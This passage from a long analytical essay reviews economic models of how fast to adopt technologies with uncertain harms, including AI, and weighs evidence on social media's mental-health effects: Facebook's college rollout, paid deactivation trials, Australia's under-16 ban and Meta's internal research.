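If the technology is harmful, the planner finds this out by the end of the first period with probability x. Half of full use gives an even chance of detection, and no use gives no chance. There are no false alarms. If no harm appears, the planner uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of harm from µ to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx).

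Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. Full use in the first period brings a benefit of b and an expected damage of µd. It also settles whether the technology is harmful. With probability 1 − µ it is safe, and the planner collects b again in the second period. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and gets nothing more. The total value is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

which is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own expression.) A planner who could not learn would use the technology only if µ were below b/d, a stricter limit. Between the two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period as the price of information.

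Now suppose that whoever adopts the technology in the first period has to keep using it in the second. If a quiet first period would persuade the planner to move to full use, the value of starting at x is

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner could expect from using x now and everything later, whatever happened in between. The second part is the value of learning. It depends on both x, the chance of detecting a real harm, and 1 − x, the share of use that the planner can still prevent. At x = 0 nobody learns anything, and at x = 1 nobody can act on what they learn. The best choice in between is

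x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2µδ(d − b))

If this comes to more than 1, the planner chooses full use. If the total value comes out negative, the planner chooses none.

Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, so that a harmful technology does four times as much damage as good.

| Probability of harm (µ) | Best first-period use if reversible | Value | Best first-period use if irreversible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
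| 0.10 | Full | 1.410 | Full | 1.140 |
| 0.25 | Full | 0.675 | Half | 0.169 |
| 0.35 | Full | 0.185 | None | 0 |

At µ = 0.35, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. If use is reversible, the expected gain of 0.585 in the second period exceeds this loss, and full use is worthwhile up to a µ of about 0.39. If use is irreversible, the formula for x gives about 0.29, but starting at that level has a negative expected value, so the planner does better not to adopt at all. In this example, irreversible adoption should be full up to a µ of about 0.15, partial up to about 0.29 and zero above that.

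The published version of the paper, Gans (2025), likewise concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible. But the model is so simple that one of its results deserves suspicion. When use is reversible, the planner's best choice is always to adopt fully or not at all, and never to run a pilot, because the model assumes that the millionth user adds as much to the detection of harm as the first.

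### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about harm as time passes, no matter how many people use the technology. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability µ, the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate of λ per year, so a λ of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. Any sector using the new technology when the disaster arrives suffers damage, and with probability η it can't switch back to the old one.

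While nothing happens, the planner's belief in a disaster changes at the rate

µ′ = −λµ(1 − µ)

A quiet year is slightly more likely if no disaster is coming, so µ falls with each one. If µ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, µ drops to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this learning does not depend on use. They defend the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

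In the simplest version of the model, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > µλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of that output. The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ. The damage in a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output, is h. Acemoglu and Lensman call this δ, but δ is the discount factor in Gans's model. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the rate at which the planner expects a disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the sector's total loss in all future years if that happens.

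Optimal adoption is gradual because sectors differ in h. As µ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, switching becomes worthwhile first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. The more dangerous sectors switch later, so they avoid the damage if a disaster happens before then. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure there will be no disaster.

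The paper's most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a fast-growing technology does more damage each year in a sector that cannot stop using it. Fast growth also makes distant output a larger share of the total, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little output. Both effects work through the term ρ − g_N, which shrinks as g_N rises.

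Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology, and an initial disaster probability of 20%. They assume a 50% chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

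The faster technology should start sooner, though. With the same numbers, the first sector switches under the adoption rule after about nine years at 3.8% growth and about 18 years at 2.6%. The slower technology overtakes the faster one around year 22. So the advice is to start using the faster technology early but spread it slowly, which differs slightly from the headline result.

The 60-year figure is also sensitive to the assumed values. Growth of 3.8% is close to the 4% discount rate, so the rule multiplies the net damage in a stuck sector by 500, compared with about 71 at 2.6% growth. The initial 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because Acemoglu and Lensman also wanted to include lesser disasters. They stress that nobody knows the right values. The result holds only if a disaster's damage would exceed the value of what the technology produces.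 If damages are certain to be smaller, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption, though even a small chance of large damages lengthens the delay.

The other main result, which depends less on the numbers, is that a firm that bears only part of the damage switches too early, because it applies the same rule with a smaller h. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the firm's own damage is the square root of society's, so if a disaster costs society four times the sector's output, it costs the firm only twice that output. Solving their equations for this case gives full adoption by firms after about 31 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after about 40 instead of 59 at the higher one.

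Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order, starting with a very dangerous use because it is profitable. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the technology delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order. A tax tailored to each sector could change the order if the government knew enough to set it. A cruder option is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and leave the others free to use it.

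### Learning both ways under a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in one model in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm chooses its technology's level, which can represent how widely it deploys an AI system or how far it develops one. The level can never fall. Higher levels increase society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. Information comes in as the level rises and as time passes.

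Some side effects appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. A brief mass launch would miss them, and a long pilot with few users might too. Combining the results of both might not reveal them either.

The regulator in this model has a harder job than the social planner. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm might discover or how much risk it would accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule with the highest guaranteed result for the regulator, whatever the firm learns and however skewed its incentives are.

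Their rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only what she knows. That path sets a maximum level for each period. The firm can go up to the maximum free of charge but may not exceed it. The regulator revises the maximum as evidence comes in from use or from the passage of time.

The proof is long, but its reasoning is fairly intuitive. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, she cannot do better than choosing the path herself, so no rule can guarantee a better result. Under the speed limit, a firm that moves at the maximum speed produces exactly this result. A firm that goes slower has either learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason for it to slow down is also a good enough reason for society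 to do so. The speed limit therefore never leaves the regulator worse off than choosing the path herself.

Other rules can match this guarantee, for instance by rewarding a firm for pushing up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to drop the reward, because it would encourage the firm to keep going after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with finitely many technology levels, the plain speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace.

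This result gives some support to the speed limits that Amodei proposed for AI, but less to Anthropic's fixed 14-day wait, which the company chose itself and which isn't based on any regulator's estimate of the risk. Choosing the rule with the best worst case is also cautious, and a regulator who knew roughly what firms were likely to learn could perhaps do better on average with another rule. The theorem doesn't determine how fast is too fast, since the limit comes from the regulator's own beliefs, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it.

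### Whether learning requires use

Gans attributes his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to how they model learning. He calls their version "lab learning" because it works as if researchers could discover the harms without releasing the technology. He compares a planner's choice in the first period with the choice the same planner would make if learning were impossible. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning, because µ is below b/d.

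| | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning requires use | More use | Less use for an optimist, more for a moderate pessimist |
| Learning takes only time | No change | Less use for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

In the earlier example with µ = 0.35 and reversible use, full use was worth 0.185. If a laboratory could detect a real harm in the first period with probability s, without anyone using the technology, then waiting one period and adopting if the laboratory finds nothing would be worth δ(b − µd + µs(d − b)), or 0.9(1.05s − 0.4). This is more than 0.185 only if s exceeds about 0.58. A planner whose tests are that good should wait, even though the technology could be withdrawn after adoption.

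The argument is partly about how well testing works, which presumably differs between technologies. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials, because researchers in the laboratory study the same processes that operate outside it. Tests work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, AI could demotivate students by making school assessment harder, but over a longer period it could also give them new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's plain-language account of his argument, adds that the case for a pause depends on learning something during the pause. RAND's simulation of early deployment of self-driving cars similarly relies on the cars improving through driving.

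Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a third option besides mass release and waiting, a beta test in which a developer gives an AI system to a limited group. The chance that the test yields information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of testers, κ is the number that would make information certain, and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of yielding information, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. The first testers therefore add much more to that chance than the last, and some testing is always worthwhile if the risk is too high for immediate release. This formula seems more realistic than Gans's assumption for harms that affect many users, and less so for very rare ones.

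In that model, developers ignore most of the harm to others, so they run larger tests than a planner would and release some systems that a planner would only test. Guerreiro and colleagues would have a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test, and then decide whether the results justify wider release or withdrawal. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a test of this kind, although the firm chose it without a regulator.

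Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why making developers pay for harm after the fact may not be enough. An optimistic developer expects to pay little and so releases too much. Gans (2024), however, finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues' objection matters most where developers and regulators disagree strongly about the risks, as they do about AI.

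People might also adopt too slowly. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study irreversible adoption by many separate users when evidence arrives gradually. Each adopter produces information that helps everyone else decide, but ignores that benefit when choosing whether to adopt. Gans makes a similar point about countries, which can wait and learn from their neighbours' experience. Private choices can therefore produce both too much harm and too little information, and whether adoption is too fast on balance depends on which problem is larger.

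*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to do safety research with pausing later, when stronger models might make the research more productive. Early knowledge can lose value as AI advances. If half of its value remains after each unit of progress in capability, a quarter remains after two. Pausing later is worthwhile only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have lost value, and even then it leaves people less protected in the meantime. Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little relies on both conditions.

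### Whether use can be reversed

In Gans's example, with µ at 0.35, reversibility alone determines whether the technology is used fully or not at all. Most real technologies fall between fully reversible and irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to remove language models once students rely on them, even if the models turn out to harm learning. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

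Withdrawing a technology does not always end the damage, either. In Gans's reversible case, a harmful technology does no further damage once people stop using it, but the hearing loss in the earbud example is permanent. Suppose that everyone harmed in the first period suffers the same damage again in the second. In the example with µ at 0.25, full use in the first period was worth 0.675 but now has an expected loss of 0.225, even though the planner can still withdraw the technology at once. Gans's argument for speed therefore requires reversible damage as well as reversible use, unless the damage is small or improbable.

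None of these models includes Collingridge's point that reversal becomes harder as use spreads. Gans treats adoption as either wholly reversible or wholly irreversible, Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to reverse adoption, and Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out reversal. Including that effect would strengthen the case for pilots.

Gans suggests that governments could keep options open by funding AI designs that the market neglects, so that there is an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. They could also prepare remedies in advance, such as stronger cybersecurity. He notes that when adoption is reversible, remedies partly replace early learning by use, because finding a harm quickly matters less if the harm can do less damage.

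### Whether silence is good news

All of these calculations depend on what people conclude when no harm appears. The absence of harm is evidence of safety only if a harmful technology was less likely than a safe one to show none. In Gans's model it is strong evidence, because full use always exposes a real harm within one period. If full use instead exposes the harm with probability s, then at µ = 0.35 with reversible use, the value of full use becomes 0.945s − 0.76, which is positive only if s is above about 0.80. A one-in-five chance of missing the harm is therefore enough to remove the case for accepting an early loss in order to learn. At µ = 0.25 or below, full use still has a positive value on average, but the planner will sometimes continue with a harmful technology in the belief that it is safe.

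Slow harms violate the assumption most clearly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is as likely to happen in the first year as in any later one, so each year without one lowers the estimated probability of disaster. If a harm always took 15 years to appear, their formula would lower that probability from 20% to about 11% after just under 15 years, when it should still be 20% because nothing could have happened yet. A planner who knew about the delay would allow for it, but people rarely know in advance how long an unknown harm takes to emerge. Guerreiro and colleagues let short-run effects differ from long-run ones, but only by an error that averages zero, so their model omits the bias towards finding products safe that a test of a slow harm would have.

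Diffuse harms, such as a small rise in a common problem like insomnia, are also hard to detect because researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use the product. This comparison is most precise when the two groups are about the same size. In Gans's model, however, the chance of detection is highest when everyone uses the technology, which leaves no non-users for comparison. Mass release can therefore make it harder to learn about diffuse harms through use, unless researchers collected good data beforehand or different groups started at different times.

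Rare, extreme harms can also take a long time to appear. A spacecraft with a one-in-25 risk of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights safely about 69% of the time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how such a record can mislead a developer. In the paper's model, a firm learns privately as it develops a technology, and each stage without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to continue. A regulator with the same belief would want to stop because she gives more weight to the harm. Under a simple tax on research and development, the resulting losses to society can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a hard quota that stays fixed even when the firm privately receives good news.

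In 2026, the same authors wrote that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, partly because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". They also noted that developers have learned a lot by continuing. But the lack of observed harm is much stronger evidence against sudden, visible harms than against slow or diffuse ones.

A harm is concealed when someone has found the evidence but outsiders haven't seen it. Here s is the chance that the firm notices the harm multiplied by the chance that it then discloses it. If a firm notices 95% of harms and discloses 80% of those, outsiders have a 76% chance of hearing about any given harm, which is below the 80% needed in the example. Meta's internal research on its social media apps is a real case of this problem, since much of it became public only through leaks and lawsuits.

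A regulator who suspects concealment should therefore treat a firm's silence as weaker evidence that its product is safe, and as no evidence if the firm would be just as likely to stay silent about a harmful product. Silence can even be evidence of harm. If firms usually publish reassuring results, a firm that stops publishing has probably found unfavorable ones.

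## Experiments on the effects of social media

During Facebook's first decade, there was almost no controlled evidence about its effects on users' mental health. No law required social media companies to test for such effects before launch. Researchers have since compared heavy and light users in more than 200 studies, but a correlation can't show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people spend more time on it. To tell the two apart, researchers need a comparable group who don't use the platform. Such a group had become harder to find by 2021, when more than half of the world's population had a social media account.

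One way to measure the effects of social media is to study the years when only some people could join. Another is to pay a random selection of users to leave.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted one group of colleges after another, and students signed up quickly wherever they could. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They collected the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and matched them with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

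Their method compares changes in mental health rather than levels. Suppose that one college got Facebook in autumn 2004 and another a year later. If an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 at the first college between spring 2004 and spring 2005, and by 0.02 at the second, the estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 0.08. Comparing changes removes the influence of permanent differences between the colleges and of events that affected students everywhere.

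The comparison would be biased if the colleges that got Facebook early were already changing differently from the others. Braghieri and colleagues therefore allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend. As a separate check, they compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. A sudden shock that hit each group of colleges just as it got Facebook could still bias the results, but it is hard to think of a plausible one.

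Facebook's arrival at a college raised the index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Braghieri and colleagues put the effect at 22% of that of losing a job. It also corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness. In that group, diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants and psychotherapy also rose. The effect was also stronger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which suggests that Facebook made people compare their social lives unfavourably with their peers'.

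The paper's boldest estimate is that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. Braghieri and colleagues call the assumptions behind it relatively strong. They also extrapolate from the effect of a simple early website, which had no news feed, to the much more elaborate products that came later. The two-point rise is safer to rely on.

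The study appeared in a journal in November 2022, more than 18 years after the first students joined Facebook, though Braghieri and colleagues had a working paper by April of that year. Most of this delay was avoidable. Students had answered the survey in the years around Facebook's arrival, and economists already made this kind of comparison routinely. Some of the statistical checks are recent, but somebody could probably have published a cruder version before 2010.

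Facebook had, in effect, widened access in stages, which left an unexposed comparison group that a mass release would have eliminated. But students' health was recorded in a general survey, and nobody seems to have used it at the time to compare colleges with and without Facebook. In Gans's model of learning by use, use reveals harm automatically. In this case, use produced the necessary data, but the data went unexamined for well over a decade.

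### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers randomly selected some of those who would accept $102 or less, paid them to deactivate, and checked that their accounts stayed inactive. The main analysis covers about 1,600 people. Those who left Facebook scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends.

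*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because both groups were paid to stay off in the first week, the trial measured the effect of five further weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the previous four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

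Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Either improvement would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Facebook result is statistically strong. The Instagram result appears significant on its own, but it does not meet the researchers' threshold after they adjust for the 61 outcomes they tested, most of which were political.

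Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with the average improvement from psychological treatments, which is 0.27. Five weeks without Facebook helped a little over a fifth as much as a typical treatment. The gap in emotional state between Republicans and Democrats in the sample was 0.48, eight times the Facebook effect.

Data from participants' phones in the 2020 trial also showed that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps, which people's own reports in the 2018 trial had not made clear. The 2020 trial therefore measures how Facebook and Instagram compare with whatever else people do on their phones, and provides little evidence about life without a smartphone.

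The 2020 trial depended on the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta placed the invitations at the top of users' feeds, and several of its employees were co-authors. The outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The results on emotional state did not appear until April 2025, almost four and a half years after the trial ended. The researchers had designed the trial mainly to study politics and published the political results first.

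### How much a small average matters

The title of a 2025 post about the 2020 trial on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Is this a lot or a little?*, is the right question to ask about the results. Sceptics can point out that an effect of 0.060 is tiny compared with ordinary differences between people, and that the Instagram result might be due to chance. Participants also knew that the researchers were paying them to leave, which may have affected their answers. Most people will not give up Facebook for even a month unless they are paid, so they presumably get something from it that a mood index does not capture. Braghieri and colleagues accept that their findings do not show that social media is harmful on balance.

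The correlational studies are also inconclusive. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the associations as often weak and variable, depending on the adolescents and what they see. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to distrust reassuring correlations as much as alarming ones.

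But a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. An improvement of 0.06 could mean that everyone feels slightly better, or that one user in ten improves by 0.6 and the rest don't change. An improvement of 0.6 would be more than twice the effect of a typical psychological treatment. In the 2020 trial, Instagram's effect seemed to come mostly from women under 25, and Facebook's from people over 35, though the researchers had not planned these comparisons and they need repeating.

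The experiments provide fairly good evidence that Facebook causes a small average harm and weaker evidence that Instagram does. They do not show that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. Allcott and colleagues cite one measure by which young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, about six times the improvement that adults in their trial got from leaving Facebook for five weeks.

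### What the trials could not test

Paying one person to leave Facebook doesn't change what that person's friends do. Someone who leaves alone may miss invitations and conversations, but if a whole school left, the invitations would presumably go out some other way. Trials of individual users could therefore understate what a group would gain by leaving together. The college study's main advantage over the trials is that it captures effects on whole communities. It found a larger effect, which is consistent with this explanation, but it also involved younger people, a different mental health index and a much earlier version of Facebook.

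The 2020 trial enrolled only adults, and the college study covers students, so neither provides direct evidence about 11-year-olds. Neither covers TikTok. The 2020 trial also excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, and they may be the users who benefit most from the platforms or the ones who find them hardest to give up.

Earlier deactivation experiments were also short, lasting between one and 12 weeks. A few weeks off social media might not undo damage that built up over years, and experiments this short can't show whether someone who joined at 12 is worse off at 20. The college study covers up to two and a half years of exposure, and the harm, if anything, grew over that time. Braghieri and colleagues caution that longer-term effects could be quite different, because users may learn to protect themselves.

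### Australia's age limit

A new Australian law is closer to a whole-community test, and it applies to the age group that the trials left out. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law covers only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

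Barnes and colleagues connect such laws with the precautionary principle in public health. The US Surgeon General's office had found too little evidence to judge whether social media was safe enough for children, and a strong version of the principle treats that uncertainty as a reason to restrict it. But the restriction came almost 22 years after Facebook's launch, when children's social lives already depended on these platforms, much as the Collingridge dilemma would predict.

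Barnes and colleagues surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the law took effect, and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Some used fake accounts or other people's, but only 2–3% used a virtual private network or proxy server, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

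The main test compares adolescents just below 16 with those just above, who should differ little except in how the law treats them. It estimated that daily use fell by five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, which rules out almost nothing. Only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off to be included, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%. Some of those just above the cut-off had also turned 16 since December and may already have lost accounts under the law, which would make any difference harder to detect.

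The simpler before-and-after figures are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. Comparing these changes, as the college study did, gives a difference of 18 points in the direction the law intended. But the groups were small, this was not the researchers' main test, and use among 12- and 13-year-olds barely changed.

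Australia's regulator, eSafety, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 over roughly the same period and published the results in July in *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. YouTube accounts for much of the second figure. Almost three-quarters of the children had watched it, while no other restricted platform reached more than about 35%. Most of the children were therefore still on social media, but many of them only watched videos.

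Half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account listed their age as 16 or above, and 18% said they had passed an age check that got their age wrong (children could give several reasons). Few had needed a clever workaround to keep their accounts. As the regulator, eSafety has an interest in blaming the platforms, but independent research by Barnes and colleagues also found that many adolescents had not faced an age check.

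### What three months can show

Three months is long enough to find out whether the platforms closed accounts and whether children found other ways in, and for some side effects to appear. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23% to 33%. The share of children who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Without a comparison group, eSafety can't tell how much of these increases came from the law, the school calendar or the children getting older.

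The studies cannot yet show whether keeping children off social media improves their mental health, because so few have stopped using it. In the eSafety study, use of restricted platforms fell by only 4.4 percentage points. If every child who stopped had gained as much as the college study implies, children's average mental health would have improved by about 0.004 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. Most children in the eSafety study reported little or no change in their well-being, but that result would be expected whether or not social media is harmful.

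The Australian studies show that a weakly enforced ban had little effect at first. Some experts went further than this evidence allows. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that Australian studies all pointed to the conclusion that "a simple ban is ineffective". The government has likened the age limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, and people do not usually judge those laws by whether every teenager obeys. Such a law could work partly by changing what families regard as normal. In the eSafety study, the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, even though most still did.

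Later data are more limited. A commercial survey at about six months found that 78% of under-16s still had access, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). This is close to eSafety's figure, but the surveys differ too much to treat the small gap as a trend. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked another 300,000 by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. In December 2026, Meta reported a first-year total of 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026)). These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

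The government has responded by trying to enforce the law more strictly. In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence of what companies had done (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). If enforcement succeeds, later surveys will be a much better test of whether the age limit helps. Both research teams scheduled another round for the end of 2026, and eSafety plans one more a year later. Other governments have acted without waiting for the results, including Britain, which announced plans for a similar ban in June 2026.

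### How long the evidence took

| Event | Date | Time since Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook opens to the general public | September 2006 | 2 years 7 months |
| Earliest trial of a week or more off social media that Allcott and colleagues list | 2016 | About 12 years |
| Working paper on the 2018 deactivation trial | January 2019 | 14 years 11 months |
| Journal publication of the college study | November 2022 | 18 years 9 months |
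| Working paper on the 2020 deactivation trial | April 2025 | 21 years 2 months |
| Australia's age limit takes effect | December 2025 | 21 years 10 months |

The 2020 trial was the first to estimate Instagram's effect specifically. Its results came out about 14 and a half years after Instagram launched in October 2010.

These dates show when outside researchers produced controlled evidence. Credible signs of harm may have appeared earlier, and counting Meta's internal deactivation study and other company research could shorten the detection lag and lengthen the other two lags. If the first credible sign came in January 2019, the detection lag was almost 15 years, and the correction lag is nearly eight years and still growing because nobody has shown that the age limit reduces harm. If the college study was the first credible sign instead, the detection lag was almost 19 years and the correction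 lag is four years so far.

Researchers found the weaknesses of the age limit much sooner. About six weeks after it took effect, a survey of parents for eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* found that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts. Counting accounts is far easier than measuring depression, which explains much of the difference in speed. eSafety and Barnes and colleagues had also designed their studies around the law before it began, whereas Braghieri and colleagues had to rely, years later, on students' answers to a general health survey.

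## What company documents and court cases show about social media

Facebook staff were studying harm to users before the large outside trials reported their results. In the summer of 2017, a data science intern circulated an internal note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" He used a survey of 1,300 users and a model to conclude that the company could call nearly 200,000 people addicted. He asked to discuss this with Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's news feed and now runs Instagram. Mosseri did not meet him, and later testified that he couldn't meet every intern who contacted him.

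The note became public after American school districts sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The districts' lawyers quoted it in a brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (November 2025). If the note counts as the first credible sign of harm, Facebook's detection lag falls from almost 15 years to about 13 and a half.

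Records like these can show when a company knew something, which published research usually can't. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the brief's quotations to help win their case, drawing on exhibits numbered up to at least 1,182. Meta objects that they quoted selectively.

### What Meta's surveys found

In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use". Meta applied the term to people who said that, very often or always, they felt guilty about their use or unable to control it and that it damaged their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The researchers classed 3.1% of users as severe cases and 55% as mild ones, and the results went to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound. The districts' lawyers call that false, but whether it is depends on whether mild cases count. A year later, a survey of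 42,000 people in several countries put problematic use at 12.5%. Meta had changed the questions and the mix of countries, so the figures don't show that the problem quadrupled.

The 2019 research on Instagram dealt more directly with teenagers. In surveys of 30,000 users in May and October, teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas. In a separate survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

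Some of the most alarming figures apply to smaller groups than they may appear to. Of the teenagers who had wanted to kill themselves, 6% said the feeling started on Instagram. If one teenager in ten had felt that way, the 6% would be 0.6% of all teenagers, still a great many people on a platform of Instagram's size. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Another slide gave a similar figure, 32%, for girls describing times when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta made this point in 2021, and added that on every issue in the research except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

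Teenagers can also be wrong about what makes them unhappy, so these surveys do not establish cause. They are still a credible sign of harm and a reason to run an experiment.

The date of that first sign is uncertain. The districts' lawyers rely on a work plan in which a senior Instagram researcher recommended alerting people to the product's effect on their brains. Their brief dates the plan to around the end of 2019, but two pages later it dates another page of the same exhibit to 2017. The exhibit may combine material from different years. Using the 2017 date would add about two years to both the disclosure lag and the correction lag.

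### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta researchers designed an experiment that staff called Project Mercury. They planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who kept using the apps as normal. Meta partnered with the survey firm Nielsen, and the team could combine survey answers with records from the apps and participants' phones. Staff thought the design was much better than those of outside studies.

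In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then halted the project. Internally, it attributed the results to "the existing media narrative around the company", meaning that participants had read that Facebook was bad for them and answered accordingly.

When the brief became public, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He added that Meta had listened to parents for over a decade and "made real changes to protect teens", according to Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

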